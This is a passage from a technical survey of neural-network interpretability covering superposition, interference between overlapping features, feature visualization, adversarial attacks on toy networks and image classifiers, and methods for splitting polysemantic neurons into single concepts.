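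Rotation is most likely in layers that don't apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. One could rotate all the activations in such a layer and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the network's outputs, so nothing favours features that line up with neurons. A ReLU on each neuron removes this freedom. When Elhage and colleagues added one to the hidden layer of their network, many neurons each came to represent a single feature. As they made the features sparser, more neurons came to represent several features, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. They consider this version flawed, though, because the network doesn't need the hidden ReLU to copy its input, and training tends to find ways around it.

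A neuron can also come to respond to several features by chance. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with at least as many neurons as features, so that each feature could have had its own direction. The random starting weights can still lead several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified settings and observed it in trained networks. Even with 100 neurons and only ten features, at least two features would share a neuron 37% of the time if each settled on one at random.

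Researchers can't distinguish these causes using only a list of the things that excite a neuron. For evidence of superposition, they need to know the feature directions and show that they can read more features from the layer than it has dimensions. In a real network, they have to estimate those directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

Retraining the network from different starting weights could help identify which pairings of features arise by chance, since accidental pairings should change from run to run. Pairings that recur would suggest a cause in the data, and Elhage and colleagues did find that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a direction. It would be informative to check whether retrained copies of InceptionV1 also represent cars in neurons that detect dogs.

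### The best input for a feature direction

We can use the linear model to calculate how much of the best input consists of feature 1 when we maximize the reading $f_1\cdot h$ along that feature's correct direction. The calculation in this part is not a published result.

Let there be $n$ features with directions of length 1, spread evenly through $m$ dimensions. Evenly means that no direction in the layer gets more than its share of the features:

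$$\sum_j f_j f_j^{\top}=\frac{n}{m}\,I$$

Mathematicians call such a set a *tight frame*. The reading is a weighted sum of the strengths, as the cat-and-car neuron was:

$$f_1\cdot h=\sum_j a_j\,(f_1\cdot f_j)$$

The weight of the target is $f_1\cdot f_1=1$, and the other weights are the overlaps. Let the squares of the strengths add up to at most 1. The best strengths are then proportional to the weights, just as 0.8 and 0.6 were, and the highest reading is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Even spacing fixes that sum:

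$$\sum_j (f_1\cdot f_j)^2=f_1^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_j f_jf_j^{\top}\Bigr)f_1=\frac{n}{m}$$

So the highest reading is $\sqrt{n/m}$. The target contributes 1 to a total of $n/m$, so its share of the input's squared size is $m/n$.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the target feature alone gives a reading of 1, and the best input gives 2.24. The target is the strongest single feature in that input, at 0.45, but it accounts for only 20% of the input's squared size. The other 99 features make up the remaining 80%, although a typical one has a strength of only 0.09.

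This calculation allows negative strengths, which make no sense if a strength measures how much of something is present. If strengths can't be negative, the best input leaves out every feature whose overlap with the target is negative. Suppose half of the squared overlap with other features comes from positive overlaps. The sum then falls from 5 to 3, the highest reading is 1.73, and a third of the input lies on the target.

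The result depends on the assumption that half of the squared overlap is positive. If only a fifth is positive, the reading is 1.34 and the target's share is 56%, and if four fifths are positive, the reading is 2.05 and the share is 24%. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for tight frames in which all overlaps have the same size. With more than $m+1$ features, at most one direction can have overlaps that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. But their bound is loose and doesn't guarantee an even split.

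The arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks are much more favourable:

| Arrangement | Features / dimensions | Highest reading | Target's share | Highest reading, no negative strengths | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 / 3 | 1.15 | 75% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Triangle | 3 / 2 | 1.22 | 67% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Opposite pair | 2 / 1 | 1.41 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
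| Pentagon | 5 / 2 | 1.58 | 40% | 1.09 | 84% |
| Even spread, half positive | 100 / 20 | 2.24 | 20% | 1.73 | 33% |

In the first three rows every overlap is negative, so no other feature can raise the reading unless its strength is negative. This helps explain why the networks learned these arrangements when they had few features to store. Interference from other features becomes a serious problem when many features share each dimension and positive overlaps are unavoidable.

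Elhage and colleagues use the same ratio for another purpose. They define the *dimensionality* of a feature as

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert f_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat f_i\cdot f_j)^2}$$

where $\hat f_i$ is $f_i$ scaled to length 1, and interpret it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It equals the target's share when strengths may be negative. A feature with two fifths of a dimension, as in the pentagon, makes up two fifths of its own best input.

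Reading along some other direction doesn't help on average. For any direction $v$, the target's share of the best input is $(v\cdot f_i)^2$ divided by the sum of $(v\cdot f_j)^2$ over all features. Choosing the best $v$ separately for each feature makes these shares add up to $m$, provided that the features span the layer. The average over $n$ features is therefore at most $m/n$, however the directions lie. One feature can have a share of 100% if its direction is perpendicular to all the rest, but the other features' best shares then add up to only $m-1$.

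For evenly spread features, the best linear readout keeps the same direction and only multiplies the reading by $m/n$. Shi and colleagues show that optimizing the readout this way cuts the average reconstruction error by a factor of $n/m$, which is 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. The input that maximizes the reading stays the same, so a readout can become much more accurate on average without becoming harder to exploit.

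The other limits on the strengths matter as much here as they did for cats and cars. If the strengths must add up to at most 1, the best input is the target alone, because no overlap exceeds 1. If each strength can separately rise to 1, the best input contains every feature with a positive overlap at full strength. With about 50 such features besides the target, each with an overlap of 0.2, the reading is about 11, and only 1 of that comes from the target.

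### What thresholds and natural images change

A ReLU with a negative bias removes weak interference, which is how the small networks handle positive overlaps, and it works well on ordinary inputs. But it doesn't change which input produces the highest output, because above the threshold a higher reading still gives a higher output. The bias even increases the mixture's relative advantage. With a bias of −0.5, the target alone produces an output of 0.5 and the mixture 1.74, so the ratio between them rises from 2.2 to 3.5.

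Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that thresholds perform differently on random inputs than on chosen ones. In their model, each feature is either on or off, and the network succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the features that are on. If the feature directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the network almost always succeeds on random inputs when the number of active features is well below $m/\log n$. If it must succeed on every combination of features, success is guaranteed only for up to about $\sqrt m$ active features.

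One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and any two feature directions overlap by either 1/7 or −1/7. They show an input with six active features that the network reads correctly, but correct readings are guaranteed for all inputs only up to three active features. With four active, the reading of an absent feature can rise to 4/7 and the reading of a present feature can fall from 1 to 4/7, so no threshold separates the two cases. Seven active features with positive overlaps give an absent target feature a reading of 1, the same as if the target were active alone. Random data would seldom contain such a combination, but a search that maximizes the reading moves directly toward it.

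Thresholds in earlier layers can make the search harder. The mixture for 100 features needs dozens of them at about a tenth of full strength, but a car detector with a threshold may output nothing when the evidence for a car is that weak. The search would then have to divide the limited strength available among fewer features, making each one stronger.

Keeping the image natural has a similar effect if natural images contain few active features at a time. With at most three active features and a limit on squares, the highest reading in the example with 100 features is 1.04, and 93% of the input lies on the target. With at most ten active features, the highest reading is 1.17, and 73% of the input lies on the target.

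Which features are combined matters as well as how many. If networks keep features that occur together nearly perpendicular, as the small ones did, then fur, ears and eyes should hardly raise one another's readings. Optimization would instead raise the activation mostly by adding things that seldom appear beside a dog. A regularizer that excludes such odd combinations would then remove much of the interference, while a weak one would allow them. Odd combinations in an optimized image are therefore a rough sign of interference, although a neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts would produce them too.

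All these figures assume that the search can set each feature's strength independently. In an image, the strengths are linked because the pixels that form a wheel may also form part of an eye. The calculation shows how much other features could raise the activation under superposition, but only experiments can measure how much of that increase a search over pixels or text achieves.

### Connections that arise from overlap alone

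The overlaps can also be viewed as weights. In the small network, the strength of feature $j$ affects the output for feature $i$ with the weight $U_{ij}=f_i\cdot f_j$, an entry of the matrix $U=W^{\top}W$. The network's task is to copy each feature, so it needs only the weights from each feature to itself. The other weights exist only because the feature directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a note by researchers at Anthropic, calls them *interference weights*.

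The derivative of the reading with respect to $a_j$ is $U_{ij}$, so gradient ascent treats an interference weight of 0.2 the same as a weight of 0.2 that the network needs. Interference weights alone produce the 80% of the best input that lies on other features.

The note defines interference weights in two ways. The first compares the observed weights with those the network would have if every feature had its own dimension, and attributes the difference to interference. The second removes one weight at a time and counts it as interference if the network performs no worse without it. Both definitions are based on a weight's effect on ordinary data, so a weight that counts as interference can still help activation maximization raise a neuron's activation.

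Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, as in the calculation above. Each feature was active 2% of the time. They trained a second copy from a different random start and compared the weights. The needed weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

This suggests a way to check optimized inputs. If an input raises the neuron's activation through interference, its extra features should have little effect in a second copy of the network, while the target feature should raise the activation in both. The result may be less clear with real data, because correlations between features influence which ones overlap, so two copies could share some interference.

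In that first network, size alone almost separated the needed weights from the interference, but the separation is less clear in real networks. Researchers studying a small language model had found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, whose meaningful connections overlapped in size with apparently accidental ones. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute combinations of its inputs instead of copying them. Many needed weights were no larger than the interference, so deleting all small weights would also delete some that matter.

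Testing every weight in a large model takes too much compute, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have a hundred trillion possible connections. The note tries indicators that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect on the data. The weights selected this way can preserve most of the network's performance even if many needed weights are missed, since a few weights account for much of it.

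Olah and colleagues describe the note as very preliminary. They think research on whether a model's aims are safe can probably ignore interference weights, which don't help the model do its task, but they aren't fully convinced. Their reasoning is most plausible when the network runs on ordinary inputs. It is much less reassuring when someone optimizes an input to raise one of the network's activations, because interference that averages out over the data can then add up.

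## Experiments on whether optimization uses the overlap between features

In the linear model, a search can raise a feature's reading by adding other features whose directions overlap with it. Most experiments on whether searches really do this have used adversarial attacks instead of activation maximization. The two methods have much in common. Both keep the weights fixed and follow the gradient of a response with respect to the input. An attack starts from a natural input $x_0$ that the network correctly assigns to class $s$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that gives class $t$ the higher score:

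$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; z_t(x_0+\delta)-z_s(x_0+\delta)$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the two class scores, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Activation maximization usually starts from noise and has no such limit, but its regularizer favours natural-looking images.

In the linear model, the budget doesn't affect which features the search uses. A given change to the input raises the reading by the same amount wherever the search starts, so the best small change has the same direction as the best input overall. Other features therefore make up the same share of both.

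Real networks are approximately linear only over short distances. An attack depends on the slope near one photograph, while activation maximization moves far enough to switch many neurons on and off. A regularizer also suppresses some of the faint, unnatural patterns that attacks use. Attacks can therefore show that searches use overlap, but not how much of an optimized image comes from it.

### Attacks on the small networks

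Elhage and colleagues tested the connection between feature overlap and adversarial attacks in their small networks. An attacker can exploit the interference weights by shifting each of the other inputs slightly in the direction of its weight, so that the small effects add up.

Each attack could change the input by 10% of the average input's size. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most effective change of that size for each feature, then used the one that most harmed the network's performance. As the networks stored more features, their vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension. The earlier calculation gives a similar relationship for a single output. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the largest possible change in the output grows with $\sqrt{n/m}$, so the squared error grows with $n/m$.

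Elhage and colleagues had first tried to find the attacks by gradient descent. This worked poorly with extremely sparse features, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which left no gradient to follow. Activation maximization can get stuck in the same way, so a failed search is weak evidence that no strongly activating input exists.

More training data would not necessarily make these networks safer, since superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. They are reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other convincing explanations.

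### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. The input consists of $k$ groups of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers, where $m < k$, and computes the class scores from those. After an attack, the researchers add up the groups again and count the attack as successful only if the network's answer has changed and the correct answer hasn't.

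Because both steps are linear, they could also derive the best attack from class $s$ to class $t$:

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

The matrix $W_e$ compresses the input, and the network reads the score for class $c$ along the direction $w_c$. In the trained networks, the inputs for each class $c$ are stored roughly along $w_c$. The attack therefore changes the inputs for any third class in proportion to that class's overlap with $w_t-w_s$.

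One of their examples has three classes in two dimensions. The first two have the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the third has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack from the first class to the second changes the three classes' inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If the third has the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41, so half of the attack's squared size is on the third class, which is neither the source nor the target. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the best attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how crowded they are.

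Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the budget. For networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes, each with three classes per dimension, the cosine similarity between the found and predicted changes was 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, compared with about 0 for random directions. With a bias and a ReLU added to the outputs, the similarity was still 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger networks. A search that only estimated the gradient from differences in the score reached 0.86 and 0.79.

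The match is to be expected in the linear network, because the gradient of $z_t-z_s$ is exactly the predicted direction at every input and a gradient search should therefore find it. The experiment's new finding is that trained networks arrange their classes so that this direction includes inputs for unrelated classes.

An independent replication in 2026 found a similarity of 1.00 for all three sizes, probably because it let the search continue after the network's answer had changed. As a stricter baseline, it used only random changes that happened to fool the network. These changes had a similarity to the predicted direction of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for the three sizes. A successful attack evidently has to point partly in that direction, so the baseline of 0 makes the match look more distinctive than it is, especially in the smallest network.

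### What happens when the overlap is removed

A network with as many dimensions as classes can give every class its own perpendicular direction. In this setting, Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts at each budget they tested, and none succeeded. They also measured the percentage of inputs that networks classified correctly under attack as the number of classes per dimension increased. The table includes the replication's results.

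| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The first row seems to conflict with the 1,000 failed attempts, because 8% of inputs still ended up misclassified with five classes in five dimensions. Some of these may be inputs that the network already got wrong or whose correct class changed, but Stevinson and colleagues don't explain the difference.

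Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could by itself reduce accuracy. But four classes in two dimensions did worse than five classes in five dimensions, in both the original experiment and the replication. The replication trained its networks for longer and started its attacks from random points, which may explain why its exact figures differ.

In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

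These tests show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so overlap may be the main weakness when a network is short of dimensions and a minor one elsewhere.

### When two networks share the same overlaps

As suggested earlier, one way to detect interference is to run an optimized input through a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start. If the extra features raise the target's activation only because of accidental overlaps, they should have little effect in the second copy. The test works less well if the two copies have similar overlaps.

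Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on three types of data and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each type:

- When the inputs were independent, attacks on one network succeeded on the other 5% of the time.
- When each class tended to be active together with one partner class, 33% succeeded.
- When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together, 98% succeeded.

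The overlaps also became more similar in the same order. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92. If two networks have the same overlaps, their best attacks are identical even if one layer is rotated relative to the other, because the formula depends only on the dot products between directions.

The second-copy test is useful for independent features but can fail for strongly correlated ones. If the angle between "dog" and "sofa" is the same in both copies, adding a sofa will raise the dog reading in both, and the sofa will appear to be part of the network's "dog" feature.

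The replication also found that correlations made overlaps more similar and helped attacks transfer, but that correlated features don't always avoid overlapping. Classes that were often active together stayed nearly perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, but merged onto a shared direction when dimensions were scarce. In that case, fur and ears could raise each other's readings, and an optimized image containing both would look natural, so odd combinations would no longer be a reliable sign of interference.

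### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on small photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how strongly each attack pushed the score of every class and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_t-w_s$. They left out the source and target classes, whose scores the attack is designed to change.

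On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Increasing weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, produced the same pattern without a narrow layer. The stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

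The pattern also appeared in ResNet-50. With a two-dimensional layer, the model had a correlation of 0.80 and classified 94.5% of the unattacked images correctly. Poor accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, even though the vision transformer classified only 58.7% correctly with the same layer width.

However, the correlation means something different here from the match in the grouped-sum task. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. These scores are outputs, which change together because the network computes them all from the same two to ten numbers, and lowering the horse score doesn't help the attack. In the grouped-sum task, the numbers for other classes are inputs, and changing them is part of how the attack succeeds. The image experiments show that overlap affects the side effects of an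 attack, but they are weaker evidence that the attack depends on overlap.

Another result from the same networks supports this reading. As the layer widened from two to ten dimensions on CIFAR-10, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy under attack barely changed, rising from 11.5% to 13.8%, and it fell from about 20% to about 15% as a fraction of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

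Stevinson and colleagues cite this uniformly low accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply due to low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve as the layer widened. But if overlap between class directions were the main weakness, removing most of it should have helped much more. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter, because the experiment left those layers unchanged.

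The trained image classifiers also tended to develop similar overlaps from different random starts. For example, cats lay closer to dogs than to most other classes. With the narrow layer, the correlation between two networks' overlaps was between 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the collection and the width. This similarity between networks makes the second-copy test doubtful for class scores. One exception was an extensively pretrained transformer that made almost no errors on CIFAR-10. Its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. Stevinson and colleagues think that networks develop similar overlaps when they have difficulty distinguishing the same pairs of classes.

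### Training networks to resist attacks

If attacks exploit overlap, a network that learns to resist them should reduce its overlaps. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, as in the calculation above.

Gorton and Lewis first controlled the amount of superposition and measured how vulnerable networks were to attack. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that each feature was active from 10% to 100%. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. Vulnerability clearly dipped only once, when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are easier to attack than others, as in the example with three classes.

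Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs under attack, so the networks were not all tested under the same conditions. Gorton and Lewis argue that this difference should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer ReLUs pass the gradient when fewer features are active.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the data the same. They gave attacked inputs half the weight in training. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the networks they plotted in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without this training as with it. An attack on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once, while an attack on the resistant network activated about as few features as an unaltered input did. Of the toy experiments, this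 one comes closest to showing that a search uses other features.

The two experiments are good evidence of a causal link in both directions in small networks. But some of the resistant networks were less vulnerable than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the number of features per dimension can't be the only factor.

The amount of superposition in a real classifier, ResNet18, could not be set directly, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions trained against attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and found that, at a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more resistant networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reason that a layer is easier to reconstruct when it holds fewer features with less interference, and they could think of no other change that would have the same effect.

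One such change might be that the network effectively uses fewer dimensions. Activations that vary along only a few directions are easy to reconstruct however much the features overlap. The weight-decay experiment by Stevinson and colleagues even suggests that interference can increase as the effective dimension falls. Measuring the effective dimension of the resistant networks would help to rule out this explanation. Gorton and Lewis may also have used a different network from the ResNet18 they name, because they report layer widths of 256 to 2,048 and ResNet18's last layer has only 512 dimensions.

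### Optimized images in real networks

When Geirhos and colleagues studied activation maximization itself, their optimized images began to produce activations like those of same-class photographs only in the last third of InceptionV1's layers. They measured similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

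The low similarity in the earlier layers is consistent with the search combining many features that seldom occur together. But high-frequency noise and the absence of ordinary backgrounds would also produce unusual activations. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because it records the activations of neurons without identifying the features behind them.

The higher similarity in the last third of the layers doesn't rule out interference either. In the linear model with evenly spread features, the best input for feature 1 gives each feature a strength proportional to its overlap with the target. The layer's activations are then

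$$h=\sum_j a_j f_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/m}}\sum_j (f_1\cdot f_j)\,f_j=\sqrt{n/m}\;f_1$$

This follows from the earlier calculation and is not a published result. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the activations have exactly the same pattern as those for the target alone, only 2.24 times as strong. Yet the target makes up just 20% of the input's squared size. Nobody could distinguish this mixture from an unusually strong target by looking only at that layer. (If strengths can't be negative, the two patterns are similar rather than identical.)

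Geirhos and colleagues regard their comparison as a test that a visualization method can fail but can't conclusively pass. They recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a unit and other methods to confirm them.

### Networks built to mislead the search

Geirhos and colleagues also modified networks so that the optimized images had nothing to do with how the units responded to photographs. In one example, they took InceptionV1's "feather" unit and its "donut" unit and added a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimization. Two further units use this output to let one signal through and block the other:

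$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=\mathrm{ReLU}(B+C)$$

$D$ is the donut activation, $F$ the feather activation, $E$ the classifier's output and $k$ a large constant. Suppose $D=3$, $F=8$ and $k=100$. For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is 0 and the final unit $A$ outputs 8, the feather activation. For an optimized image, $E=0$, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ outputs 3, the donut activation. Activation maximization on $A$ therefore produces a donut, although in photographs $A$ responds only to feathers.

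Geirhos and colleagues replaced every class unit in this way and could make activation maximization produce any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The classifier that detects optimized images was right 99.49% of the time, and InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method, which needs no classifier, added an extra response to one layer of ResNet-50. This response stays at zero unless a unit's activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. Optimized images usually exceed that level, so the extra response then determines the direction of the search. All 512 units in the layer gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

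These manipulations were built deliberately, so they aren't evidence of how often training produces something similar. But the second method depends on a gap between the activations that photographs reach and those that a search reaches, and ordinary networks have this gap too. Superposition may be one source of it, since a mixture of features can produce a higher activation than the target feature alone. Checking which photographs activate a unit would reveal both manipulations, because the units still respond to photographs as before. However, Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate this check too.

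### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer about a unit from its optimized images alone. They assume an ideal search that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and ask whether this information helps predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new input $x$.

Without any visualization inputs, one could guess the midpoint between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

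$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that, for neural networks in general, seeing a unit's best and worst inputs can't guarantee a smaller error in predicting its activation. For any unit, there is another that has the same best and worst inputs, and the same values at those inputs, but behaves very differently elsewhere. The two inputs can't even guarantee a correct judgment of whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function they considered, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow reliable predictions of the activation itself.

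Even when a neuron computes a simple weighted sum of features, its optimized input may not show how strongly it responds to each one. Suppose one neuron computes $0.8\,a_{\text{cat}}+0.6\,a_{\text{car}}$ and another computes $0.1\,a_{\text{cat}}+1.3\,a_{\text{car}}$, where each feature's strength ranges from 0 to 1. Both neurons have the same optimized input, because both reach their maximum of 1.4 when the cat and the car are at full strength and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. But a car alone gives 0.6 in the first neuron, which is closer to the minimum, and 1.3 in the second, which is closer to the maximum.

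This depends on the limit on the inputs. The theorem lets each input vary separately between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. If instead the squares of the strengths could total at most 1, the best input would be 0.8 cat and 0.6 car for the first neuron but about 0.08 cat and 1.00 car for the second, and the two would be easy to tell apart.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that a misleading unit exists but doesn't show that trained networks contain many of them. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw only optimized images did much better than chance, so images from trained networks evidently contain useful information, though nothing guarantees this for a particular unit.

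### Counting the features in an optimized image

The most direct test would be to count the features that an optimized image activates and measure how much each one contributes to the target's activation. This is easy in the toy networks because the experimenters chose the features. Real networks have no such predefined list of features, and there seems to be no published count for them.

The closest result concerns adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis used their sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet18 and found more on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. The count was 1.1 times as high after the first layer, 2 times after the first block and 1.5 times after the second. After the third block, it was 2 to 4 times as high, depending on the attack.

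The doubled count is consistent with interference, but a successful attack could also cause it without interference. If the attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat, later layers may activate cat features while many dog features remain active. Those cat features would be responses to the new class, not side effects of overlap. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary photographs may also need extra features to represent activations unlike those in its training data.

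In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues compared attacked images with images that contained random noise, a useful control. They used autoencoders with 49,152 features on the image encoder of a CLIP model. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the attacks still worked on 89% to 99% of the images, so the autoencoders had preserved most of the attack's effect. They plotted how many features were active in each layer but did not draw conclusions from the counts.

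Counting the features active in an optimized image looks feasible in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders for the network's early layers, trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs, and shows an optimized image for each feature it presents. Researchers could optimize images for a later unit under several regularizers and count the active features in an earlier layer. The calculation for $h$ suggests that counting in the target's own layer could miss the mixture entirely.

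The researchers would need to compare the counts with those for photographs that activate the same unit, then set the extra features to zero one group at a time. If the unit's activation hardly fell, the extra features would be incidental. A large fall would show that the search relied on them, but they might belong to another concept the unit responds to. To attribute the fall to interference, the researchers would also have to show that the connections involved make no difference to the network's performance on ordinary photographs.

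## Splitting a mixed neuron into single concepts

If a neuron responds to cats and cars, even a perfect search may return only a cat, only a car or a blend. Some researchers have therefore tried to separate the concepts before making a picture, by sorting the neuron's inputs into groups, adding new channels to the network, or replacing the neuron with other directions in the layer's activation space.

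### Sorting inputs by the route they take

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each concept reaches a mixed neuron through its own set of neurons in the layer below. Their method takes the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most and needs no labels. For each photograph, it calculates how much every lower neuron $i$ contributes to the activation of the chosen neuron $k$:

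$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two activations, and the derivative measures how a small change in neuron $i$ affects neuron $k$. Suppose the lower layer has one neuron each for whiskers, wheels and sky, and neuron $k$ adds the first two and ignores the third. A cat under a blue sky gives the lower-layer activations (3, 0, 5), and a car under the same sky gives (0, 3, 5). These activations are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. The contributions to neuron $k$ are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

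The method then uses k-means to divide the lists of contributions into groups, usually two. Dreyer and colleagues call each group a virtual neuron, and assign a new photograph to the group with the nearest centre. This separated printed letters from orcas for one neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Grouping by contributions can go wrong when one concept activates the neuron through two different patterns of contributions, or when two concepts share the same pattern.

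To evaluate the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part relevant to the neuron and converted the crop into a vector with CLIP. In a good grouping, these vectors are close together within a group and far apart between groups. Their method did better than an earlier one, which groups photographs by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, for three ResNet sizes and for two to five groups. It did almost as well as grouping the crops directly with the vision model DINOv2, which they treated as an ideal visual separation.

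The earlier method probably did worse because a layer's activations also reflect parts of the scene that the neuron ignores. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations differ greatly between photographs that also contain boats and those that also contain aeroplanes.

However, CLIP is an imperfect measure of whether a split is correct. Another neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that correctly keeps them together gets a worse score. Grouping images by their contributions can also go wrong. For a neuron with many photographs of lacewings, their contributions were so similar that the lacewings formed one group and all the other images formed the second.

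Splitting matters for only some neurons. In ResNet-50, dividing the crops into two groups made each group much more uniform for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. A method that always produces two groups will split the other neurons too, even those that respond to only one concept.

We can use a virtual neuron to identify which concept probably activated the real neuron on a given photograph. But the network contains no separate activation for the virtual neuron, so there is nothing new to maximize. We could start a search from the average of each group, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their clusters, but the objective would still reward both concepts.

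### Adding channels to the network

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) divide a mixed channel into real channels that a search can maximize. Given a trained classifier and its labelled training images, their method first looks for channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the class score in over 75% of that class's training images.

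A channel can pass this test because two dog breeds share the same fur, so the next step is to compare the routes. For each class $t$, Hesse and colleagues calculate the contributions $R(x)$ of the preceding layer's channels on every training image $x$, and average them:

$$v_t=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}R(x)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images for class $t$, and $v_t$ is the *average relevance vector*. They call the channel polysemantic for classes $s$ and $t$ if

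$$\frac{v_s\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_s\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}<0.5$$

They chose 0.5 by hand, after comparing the similarities with the distance between class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes with a similarity below 0.5 had unrelated names.

The method then inserts a new layer just before the mixed channel. Two of the new channels represent one concept each, and a third, the residual channel, corrects for what both of them contain. All three start with copies of the mixed channel's incoming weights. The method removes from the first channel the connections that matter mainly to the second concept, and the reverse for the second channel. The residual channel keeps only the connections that belong to neither concept in particular. The original channel then receives

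$$c=c_1+c_2-c_3$$

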